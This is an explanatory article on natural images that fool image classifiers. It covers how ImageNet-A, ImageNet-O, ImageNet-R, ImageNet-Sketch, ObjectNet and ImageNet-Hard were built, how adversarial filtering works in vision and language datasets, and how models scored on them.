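# Natural Images That Fool Classifiers: Hard Photographs, Renditions and Unusual Views

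## What is a naturally occurring hard example?

A natural hard example is an unmodified real image that people recognise but many image classifiers get wrong. An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, for instance, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) ran several photographs of a swimming American alligator through classifiers. "American alligator" was on the list, but the classifiers' predictions included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel, and changed erratically from one frame to the next.

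The literature often uses the name "natural adversarial example" for such images. The name comes from perturbation attacks, which are small changes to an image that an attacker computes to cause an error and keeps within a limit set by a mathematical norm. A natural hard example needs no change to the pixels: somebody only has to find the picture, or take it. The main collections date from 2019 and 2020, when the best classifiers already surpassed people on the standard test by some measures, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) noted in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

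### What a classifier outputs

For every class on its list, a classifier computes a score, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability for class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A model's answer is the class it gives the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A model can be wrong even with 99% confidence. Researchers call a model calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right.

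Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also has no output for "none of these", because the probabilities must sum to 1 over the listed classes. A model could at best spread its probability evenly when shown an unknown object. Basart (2021) considered even that unrealistic in the doctoral thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, because some unknown objects will look like known ones.

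Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. Recht and colleagues write its complement, the test error, as

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of test images $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and $f$ is the classifier. The last term is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. The result is useful because it estimates $L_D$, the error rate over the whole distribution $D$ of images from which $S$ was drawn. Training usually relies on a similar assumption, set out by Basart, that training and test images are drawn independently from one distribution.

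Suppose now that a second test set $S'$ comes from another distribution $D'$. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two test errors into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The part $L_S - L_D$ reflects how far researchers have tuned their models to the particular images in $S$ by reusing them over the years. The part $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ comes from random variation in which images were sampled. For a test set of 10,000 images, it stays within about one percentage point 95% of the time. The remaining part, $L_D - L_{D'}$, is the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and those in the test. Most collectors of hard images try to make this part large.

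### ImageNet-1K

In most of this work, $D$ is the distribution behind ImageNet-1K, a subset of the much larger ImageNet database made for a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest's organisers built it. They chose 1,000 categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words into sets of synonyms, so that no category is a subtype of another. The choice is uneven, with 120 breeds of dog among the 1,000. Since 2012 the collection has had 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images.

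The organisers found candidate pictures by searching the web for each class's synonyms. They also added words from the parent category to the queries ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared the candidates with a definition of the class and voted on whether each one contained the object. A picture entered the collection once enough workers agreed. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. But according to *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, the workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, without choosing among the 1,000 classes or knowing what the others were.

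The instructions also restricted the medium. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) quote the original wording in *The Many Faces of Robustness*: "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A handful of classes, such as triceratops, still contain many images that aren't photographs. For nearly all the other classes, a model trained on ImageNet-1K learns from photographs.

ImageNet's photographs are also fairly uniform. The organisers encouraged workers to accept objects that were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, but Barbu, Mayo and colleagues point out in *ObjectNet* (2019) that ImageNet often shows objects on typical backgrounds, in few rotations and from few viewpoints. A typical background can become a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a class in the training data without being part of the object. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive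 Power* (2019), Wang, Ge and colleagues give the example of tortoises and sea turtles. People tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a model can separate the two classes quite well by their surroundings, but this cue misleads it when a sea turtle is on land.

### Convolutional networks, vision transformers and image-text encoders

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter is a grid of learned numbers, and its response at a given position measures how well the patch there matches the filter's pattern. The network then applies a non-linear function to the responses and pools them, which merges neighbouring responses and shrinks the grid. It repeats these operations layer after layer, so early responses depend on a small patch of the image and late ones on most of it. A final step turns the last responses into logits. Training adjusts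 the filters to reduce a loss that is large when the correct class gets a low probability. This procedure doesn't require the network to use an object's overall shape. Wang and colleagues argue that if a patch of fur or a colour predicts the label well enough, the upper layers can use that alone. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is a common reference model in this field.

A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping patches and converts each patch into a vector. It adds a position embedding to each vector to encode the patch's location in the image, and includes one extra vector, the classification token. The layers that follow use self-attention, in which every vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, with weights that depend on the vectors' contents. Opposite corners of a picture can therefore influence each other from the first layer, whereas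 a convolutional network combines them only after several layers. The model computes the logits from the classification token's final vector. It can be trained on the same images and with the same loss as a convolutional network.

An image-text encoder has no fixed list of classes. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a vector and can be of either design above; the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. CLIP measures the agreement between an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$ by their cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction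 and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives an $N \times N$ table. The $N$ true pairs lie on its diagonal. The contrastive objective raises their similarity and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false pairs, by minimising

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s\cos(u_i,v_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\cos(u_i,v_j)}} + \log\frac{e^{s\cos(u_i,v_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\cos(u_j,v_i)}}\right)$$

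Both fractions are softmax probabilities. The left one is the probability of the matching text for image $i$, with the texts in the batch as the classes, and the right one is the probability of the matching image for text $i$. The model learns the scale $s$ along with its other parameters, up to a cap of 100. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step is in effect a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

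Zero-shot classification reuses this matching without any of the benchmark's labelled images. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a cliff." and the text network turns the sentences into vectors. The model predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. To get probabilities, the model multiplies the similarities by $s$ and applies softmax.

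Suppose a picture of an alligator has a similarity of 0.27 to "American alligator", 0.24 to "cliff" and 0.21 to "fox squirrel". With $s = 100$ the logits are 27, 24 and 21. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the three exponentials are in the ratio $1 : e^{-3} : e^{-6}$, or about 1 : 0.050 : 0.002. Dividing by their sum gives 95.0% for alligator, 4.7% for cliff and 0.2% for fox squirrel. If the similarity for "cliff" rises from 0.24 to 0.28, cliff gets 73.1% and alligator 26.9%, so a change of 0.04 in one similarity turns a confident right answer into a wrong one. If all three original similarities fell by 0.20, alligator would still get 95.0%, even though the picture would then match none of the sentences well.

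The wording of the sentences matters because a class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet-1K, for example, has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the construction machine. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues wrote 80 sentence templates and averaged the resulting text vectors for each class.

### How an unmodified image can be hard

Some hard images are photographs of a known class under unusual conditions. The object may be at an odd angle, in an unusual place or hidden by something else, as water hides an alligator's body. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are two test sets of such photographs. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and kept only those that ResNet-50 models misclassified, which is called adversarial filtering. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned rotations,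 viewpoints and backgrounds. They did not use model errors to select the photographs.

A known class can also appear as a rendition, which depicts the object in another medium, such as a sketch, painting, cartoon, toy or embroidery. The photographs-only rule kept most renditions out of ImageNet-1K. People have little trouble with them and can recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, covers many media. Hendrycks and colleagues found its images mainly on the photo site Flickr, by searching for a class name together with a word such as "origami", "tattoo" or "graffiti". ImageNet-Sketch contains only sketches but covers all 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues searched Google for "sketch of" each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and removed irrelevant images by hand. If fewer than 50 images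 of a class remained, they made up the difference with flipped and rotated copies.

When a picture shows an object from a class the classifier doesn't know, every label it can give is wrong. ImageNet-1K includes the triceratops, for example, but not *Tyrannosaurus rex*. The most a classifier can do with a picture of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* is give its answer with low confidence, so that a user or another program can set the picture aside. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of distinguishing inputs that belong to none of the known classes from inputs that do. A long-standing baseline method treats a low maximum softmax probability as the warning sign. ImageNet-O consists of images that defeat this method. Hendrycks and colleagues took them from parts of the ImageNet database outside the 1,000 classes, and kept pictures to which a ResNet-50 had assigned one of the known classes with high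 confidence. They contrast the dataset with ImageNet-A, which changes the images but keeps the same classes, whereas ImageNet-O changes the classes and keeps the style of photograph close to that of the training set.

The table lists the five sets with the year each first appeared. *Natural Adversarial Examples*, which introduced both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, came out at a computer vision conference in 2021, and some papers cite the two sets under that date.

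| Test set | Year | Images | Classes | What it varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | 7,500 | 200, all in ImageNet-1K | Scene, background, pose and visibility, in photographs that fooled ResNet-50 |
| ImageNet-O | 2019 | 2,000 | None in ImageNet-1K; models choose among 200 known classes | The object itself, which belongs to no known class |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | 50,000 | 1,000, all in ImageNet-1K | Medium: black-and-white sketches |
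| ObjectNet | 2019 | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet-1K | Rotation, viewpoint and background |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | 30,000 | 200, all in ImageNet-1K | Medium: paintings, cartoons, toys, embroidery and other renditions |

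## How was ImageNet-A collected, and how did classifiers score on it?

Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's test images were too easy. Many are clear close-ups, and a classifier can get some right from a spurious cue, so the usual accuracy figures may overstate how well models recognise the objects themselves. They used adversarial filtering to keep such easy pictures out of ImageNet-A.

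### Choosing 200 classes

They began by choosing 200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, so that a mistake among them would be egregious. A model that takes a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier reveals less about its faults than one that takes a Persian cat for a candle. They also avoided several other kinds of class:

- rare ones, such as "snow leopard"
- ones whose appearance had changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod"
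- vague ones, such as "spiral"
- ones that often form the background of a picture, such as "valley"
- ones that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee house".

The final list still covers most of ImageNet-1K's broad categories. It keeps a few classes that resemble each other, including three kinds of butterfly, so some possible confusions are less glaring than confusing a cat with a candle.

### Filtering the photographs

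The photographs came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website where users upload and label pictures of wildlife. Users' labels and tags gave each picture a provisional class. ImageNet's own test set was too small to use, because the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no images.

The filter models were two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned one (continued its training) on the 200 classes alone. They left the other unchanged and used only the 200 relevant logits of its 1,000. The two networks were about equally accurate on ordinary images of these classes.

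Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. ImageNet-A excluded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. The 15% rule removed near misses so that the remaining errors would resemble those from an untargeted perturbation attack, which is designed to cause any wrong answer and leaves the correct class with little probability.

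The networks made some mistakes far more often than others, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes. To keep these mistakes from filling much of the dataset, a second round of filtering allowed each confusion to appear at most 15 times.

Graduate students then made the final selection by hand. Web photographs often show objects from several classes at once, which the usual annotation methods handle badly, so the students memorised the class list and spent several months choosing images. Each image had to show a recognisable object of its class and nothing from the other classes. Basart, one of the dataset's creators, notes that they could have to look through more than 1,000 images for a single class. They kept 7,500 photographs, an average of 37.5 per class.

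The dragonfly class illustrates how much each step removed:

| Step | Dragonfly images left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| Filtering with the two ResNet-50 networks | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| At most 15 images per confusion | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Selection by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one in 1,000 of the downloaded dragonfly photographs reached the dataset, but the students could have picked hundreds more if they had had the time. The 11.0% that passed the first filter is a better guide to how common hard dragonfly photographs are. That figure may be too low, since a photograph had to fool both networks on all ten crops, but it also includes photographs that the students would have rejected as unclear. Because each confusion was capped at 15 images, the shortlist of 1,452 must contain at least 97 different wrong answers.

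### Distance from ImageNet and human accuracy

To check how far the new images were from ImageNet's, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This measure passes two sets of images through a trained network called Inception and compares the resulting features. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

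The distance is zero when the means and covariances are the same. It is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set, and about 50.25 between ImageNet-A and the test set. The distribution shift is therefore large, but the distance alone doesn't show how much of it comes from the new sources and how much from the filtering.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% accuracy or more on standard ImageNet images of the same 200 classes.

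### Scores from 2019 to 2021

The two filter models fail on ImageNet-A by design, so only other models' scores are informative. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it got 2.17% of the images right, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 classes. The table shows this result with those of other models trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Model | Design | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A |
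|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network, from 2012 | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional, with extra connections between layers | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | Convolutional, 50 layers | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional, 152 layers | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Convolutional, with filters split into groups | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | ResNet-152 with redesigned building blocks | 22.4% |
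| DeiT-base | Vision transformer | 28.2% |

Images chosen to fool one model thus also fool others. Basart's strict standard for this transfer is that an unseen model should, on average, do no better than the filter model, or at least not significantly better. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 meet that standard when compared with the retrained ResNet-50. DeiT-base doesn't, though it still gets more than 70% of the images wrong.

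### Adversarial filtering in language datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues had not assumed that transfer would occur, because adversarial filtering had a mixed record in language research, where it was already common. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had made it known there with *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday events. Each question gives the start of a description, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and four possible continuations.

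The filtering was meant to solve a problem with earlier datasets. When people write the wrong answers to such questions, they leave annotation artifacts, which are habits of style that give the right answer away. A model can then score well without understanding the question. For *SWAG*, Zellers and colleagues had a language model generate 1,023 wrong endings for each description. They then repeated the following steps:

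1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a group of simple models on the training part to recognise the real ending from features of style, such as length and choice of words.
3. In the test part, replace wrong endings that these models easily spot with ones that fool them.

The simple models' accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. People later answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

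BERT, a larger language model released about two months later, closed that gap by scoring 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when they removed the description and left only the four endings, so the endings must have kept traces of style that the simple filter models had missed. They then built the new dataset using BERT as the filter model and a better language model to generate the wrong endings. People scored 95.6% on *HellaSwag* and BERT scored 47.3%. Every other model they tested scored lower than BERT, including one that fell from 59% on *SWAG* to 33.3%, where chance is 25%. In this case, filtering with a strong model also produced questions that were hard for weaker ones.

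Hendrycks and colleagues cite a different case, *PIQA*, a set of two-choice questions about physical common sense. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) filtered the questions with a method called AFLite. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 questions and used it to convert the rest into lists of numbers. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists and discards the questions whose answers the classifiers predict too reliably. BERT scored 66.8% on the remaining questions, while GPT, which has about a third as many parameters and usually does worse than BERT, scored 69.2%. BERT's errors had not transferred reliably to the weaker model, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw no guarantee that a ResNet-50's errors would transfer reliably to other models.

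The *PIQA* result is fairly weak evidence against transfer, though, because GPT was only 2.4 points ahead of BERT on a test where guessing gives 50% and people score about 95%. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment, which suggests that transfer in language is common but uneven. It applied AFLite to four language datasets with 18 different filter models. Stronger filter models generally lowered the scores of all the models tested. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The drop was disproportionately large for models built from the same base model as the filter, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter.

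ImageNet-A also discards more than these datasets do. Language researchers mostly filtered out the easiest questions, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest images and ignored those of intermediate difficulty. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applies a milder filter, AFLite, to ImageNet itself, and the strongest model's accuracy falls by nearly 21 percentage points on the filtered validation images. DenseNet-121's accuracy falls by almost 90 points between ordinary images and ImageNet-A.

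### Attempts to raise the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues next tried to improve the results, first by changing only how they trained a ResNet-50. Several of their methods were forms of data augmentation, which alters the training images so that the model sees more variety. Mixup, for example, blends two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

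Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and each label $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A picture that is 70% dragonfly and 30% banjo should get a probability of 70% for "dragonfly" and 30% for "banjo". CutMix instead pastes a region of one image into another. Cutout hides a random region, and AugMix averages several altered versions of the same image. Moment Exchange swaps statistics of the network's internal features between images. Style transfer repaints the training photographs with textures from works of art, so texture predicts the class less reliably.

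| Training of the ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K only | 2.17% |
| With style transfer | 2.30% |
| With AugMix | 3.8% |
| With Cutout | 4.4% |
| With Moment Exchange | 5.5% |
| With Mixup | 6.6% |
| With CutMix | 7.3% |
| After pretraining on Places365 | 1.56% |
| After pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |

No augmentation method added much more than five points. Adversarial training, which is meant to protect models against perturbation attacks, lowered the score slightly. Style transfer greatly improves accuracy on images with artificial corruptions, but that improvement did not carry over to the unaltered images in ImageNet-A.

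The last two rows of the table show the effect of pretraining, in which the network learns from another labelled dataset before ImageNet-1K. Pretraining on Places365, a large collection of scenes, lowered accuracy, even though earlier research had found that networks trained on it develop more detectors for objects and fewer for textures, and so might make different mistakes. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, roughly ten times as many images as ImageNet-1K, raised accuracy by 9.24 points.

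They also fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. It still got fewer than 2% of the images right, and the correct class was among its five highest-scoring answers less than 5% of the time. So unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the images were hard. Still, the network had few examples of any one kind of mistake to learn from, because 80% of the dataset is only 6,000 photographs, or about 30 per class, and they had capped repeated confusions to keep the errors varied.

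Changes to the architecture helped more. Going from 50 to 152 layers raised the ResNet's score from 2.17% to 6.1%. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation, a component that strengthens or weakens each of the network's features according to the whole image, brought the 50-layer version to 6.17%. Replacing its building blocks with those of Res2Net brought it to 14.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising path and could achieve far more than augmentation or ten times as much labelled data.

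It is less clear whether transformers scored higher because of their architecture. DeiT-small scored 19.1%, 4.5 points higher than the 50-layer Res2Net, which has about as many parameters. But DeiT's training included Mixup, which alone had added 4.4 points to the ResNet-50's score. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain the difference.

### Larger models and far more data

Other results from the same period show that enough extra data could help a great deal. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network with 480 million parameters, compared with 26 million in ResNet-50. Trained on ImageNet-1K alone, it scored 49.6% on ImageNet-A, well above any model that Hendrycks and colleagues had tested.

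Their method, Noisy Student, then added images without human labels. A "teacher" network trained on ImageNet-1K predicted labels for pictures from a Google collection of about 300 million. Xie and colleagues selected the pictures with confident predictions and balanced the classes, which gave them 81 million different additional images. A "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, learned from the predicted labels and ImageNet's own labels together. During training, they distorted the student's input images and randomly switched off parts of the network so that the student couldn't simply copy the teacher. The student then became the next teacher, and they ran three such rounds.

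Noisy Student raised EfficientNet-L2's score on ImageNet-A from 49.6% to 83.7%. The architecture stayed the same, so the whole gain came from the additional images and the training method. The network had previously classified a photograph of a dragonfly near a dark lotus leaf as a bullfrog, but now classified it correctly. Xie and colleagues also list a score of 61.0% for a ResNeXt-101 trained on 3.5 billion tagged Instagram images, though that network was far larger than the ResNeXt-101 in the earlier table. Hendrycks and colleagues had found only a modest benefit from additional data, but they tested a ResNet-50 with ten times as much data, and their finding did not hold at larger scales.

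On ordinary ImageNet images, Noisy Student improved the same network by only 2.9 points, from 85.5% to 88.4%. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found a similar imbalance when they tested 204 models. Their plot of accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes bends sharply at the ResNet-50. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among the most accurate models, each additional point on ordinary images came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

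ObjectNet and other test sets collected without a filter model show no such bend. Models lose less accuracy on them at first, but better models recover it slowly. Taori and colleagues compare ImageNet-A with *SWAG*, which BERT nearly solved within months, and take both as evidence that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular generation of models. On this view, the transfer that Hendrycks and colleagues observed was strongest for models no more accurate than the filter model and weakened quickly as accuracy rose. Image-text encoders have since surpassed all of these scores, and the best of them now differ little. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a lead of 0.6 points on ImageNet-A over a larger competing model.

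## How much of the difficulty comes from selection, framing and labels?

A low score on ImageNet-A partly reflects how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images. Suppose that two models, A and B, each misclassify 100 of the 1,000 images in a pool, and that a test set keeps only the 100 that A misclassified. A's score drops from 90% to 0% by construction. B's score depends on how many of A's errors it repeats:

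$$P(B \text{ right} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = 1 - \frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(A \text{ wrong})}$$

If the two models' errors are independent, B scores 90% on the kept images, the same as on the whole pool. If B makes exactly the same errors as A, it scores 0% on the kept images.

### How many errors do models share?

The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, so it failed on about 98% of the images that the filter models had failed on. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have scored about as well as on unfiltered photographs. Ordinary classifiers get about 90% of standard images of these classes right. The vision transformer DeiT-base failed on 72% of the ImageNet-A images, and EfficientNet-L2, when trained on ImageNet-1K alone, failed on 50%.

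Models share errors on unfiltered images too. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. If the errors were independent, even a 50% error rate for every classifier would almost certainly produce no such images.

However, the figure of 98% overstates how much two models' errors usually overlap, because ImageNet-A's filter was strict. For example, a pool might contain 100 hard images, which every model gets wrong half the time, and 900 easy ones, on which every model makes 50 errors at random. Each model is then right on about 90% of the pool. A test set of one model's errors contains 50 hard and 50 easy images, and a new model scores 72% on it. If the test set includes only images that two models both get wrong, it contains 25 hard images and about three easy ones, and the new model scores 54%,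 although no model has changed.

ImageNet-A's filter was even stricter, using two networks, ten crops and the 15% rule. Guo applied a similar rule, with one ResNet-50, to the 10,000 validation images of the same 200 classes. Only 2.3% of these images passed, whereas ordinary classifiers misclassify up to 10% of them.

Selection by hand probably had the opposite effect, because many of the photographs the students rejected would have fooled other models too. The scores therefore show that models have many errors in common, but not what fraction of a typical model's errors another model would repeat.

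### Do filtered test sets distort rankings?

A test set filtered to keep one model's errors may also rank models unfairly, by penalising those similar to the filter model more than others. In the language experiments by Phang and colleagues, a model built on the same base as the filter model usually fell several places in the ranking of 18 models, and it never rose. On two of the datasets, the strongest filters pushed every model's score into a narrow range, roughly 35% to 45%, where a few questions could change the order.

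The filters also tended to keep questions that people had labelled differently. Five people had labelled each question in these two datasets, and the stronger the filter model, the less they agreed about the questions that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

The case for filtering is that it removes questions a model can answer from spurious cues. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* tests this with artificial data: two classes of points arranged in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate. The researchers added features that gave away the class of 75% of the points, so that even a linear model could do well. AFLite judged each point by its predictability score:

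$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for point } i}{\text{all predictions for point } i}$$

Each point's score came only from classifiers that had not trained on it. In this case, filtering removed the shortcut, so the linear model performed poorly again, but a non-linear model could still separate the classes.

The same work offers some evidence that filtering can leave model rankings unchanged. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT, and BERT higher than an older model, with each of three filter models. The margins varied with the filter: RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the full dataset, by 5.6 points after filtering with RoBERTa and by 9.6 points after filtering with BERT. With the RoBERTa filter, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for people and by 30.0 points for RoBERTa itself.

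On ImageNet, the filter model was EfficientNet-B7. When the researchers trained and tested models on the filtered images, four EfficientNets lost 21 to 26 points and four ResNets lost 27 to 32. The filter model's own family therefore lost less than the ResNets, the opposite of what the objection would imply.

Phang and colleagues do not reject filtering, but they recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model's score to measure a dataset's difficulty. They suggest that combining several filter models might spread the penalty, though it would not remove the preference for disputed questions. On ImageNet-A, the retrained ResNet-50 scored about the same as DenseNet-121, which has a different design. This is weak evidence of fairness, because both scores were so close to zero that a penalty would barely show.

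### The zoom study

Some models may fail on ImageNet-A because the object is too small in the frame or surrounded by clutter. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tested how much better framing could help. A classifier usually receives one view of a photograph: software resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre. Taesiri and colleagues instead made 324 views of each photograph:

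1. They resized the shorter side to one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels.
2. They divided the result into a grid of three by three cells.
3. They cut a square of 224 by 224 pixels around the centre of each cell, and filled any missing area with black.

They then calculated an upper-bound accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct if the model gets at least one view right. This is not a score that a user could obtain, because choosing the right view requires knowing the answer. It also rewards guessing. Taesiri and colleagues set the baseline for $N$ guesses among $K$ classes at $N/K$, up to a maximum of 100%, which assumes that no guess is repeated. For independent guesses, the probability of at least one correct answer is

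$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^N$$

With 200 classes, the chance that at least one random guess is correct is 80% for 324 guesses and 16.5% for 36. Taesiri and colleagues therefore also reported results for the 36 most useful views, which they chose by repeatedly adding the view that let the classifier get the most remaining images right.

| Model on ImageNet-A | Usual view | Best of 36 views | Best of 324 views |
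|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, published baseline | 0.5% | 18.0% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1.75% | 31.37% | 42.23% |
| VGG-16, a convolutional network | 2.69% | 46.69% | 58.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 55.68% | 66.68% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 9.64% | 68.43% | 78.03% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | 97.16% | 98.45% |

We can learn little from the last column about the models trained on ImageNet, because they all score below random guessing there. The results for 36 views are more informative, with ResNet-50 scoring about three times the random baseline even though it often repeats the same wrong answer across views. This score is still somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the correct labels to select the views.

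In a simpler test, Taesiri and colleagues used the same central view for every ImageNet-A photograph. Enlarging each photograph and keeping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. They attribute the gain to a centre bias: the useful part of the picture is usually in the middle. The upper-bound accuracy for views of the centre was about 25 points higher than for the worst of the other eight positions. The gap was about one to five points on ordinary ImageNet images, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. ObjectNet has a similar centre bias, partly because of the shape of its smartphone photographs.

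ResNet-50's score started near zero by design, so almost any new view could only help it. But zooming also helped models that had not been used to filter the images. Taking ViT-B/32's most confident answer across several enlarged views raised its accuracy from 9.64% to 24.69%, without using the correct labels. A model could therefore score higher on ImageNet-A by learning to focus on the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. CLIP's accuracy, however, fell when the researchers zoomed in on the centre. They suggest that CLIP may already focus on the relevant region and that it needs some background.

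### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues used the same procedure to build a test set, ImageNet-Hard, from images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 zoomed views. They drew the candidates from ImageNet's validation set, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected by ImageNet's original method. They also added validation images with artificial effects such as fog and snow.

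The filter left 13,925 images. The researchers then cleaned the set in three steps:

1. They removed 295 images that were impossible to classify, such as an entirely black picture with the label "great white shark".
2. They flagged 3,133 images with doubtful labels. Three students checked all of these, while each of 38 others checked 50. An image stayed if all three students in the smaller group accepted its label, or if two of them did and everyone in the larger group who had seen it agreed. This step removed 2,280 images.
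3. They removed 370 images from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "tub" and "bathtub".

The final set has 10,980 images. At most about 116 of them can come from ImageNet-A, because CLIP correctly classified all but 1.55% of that dataset's photographs in at least one view.

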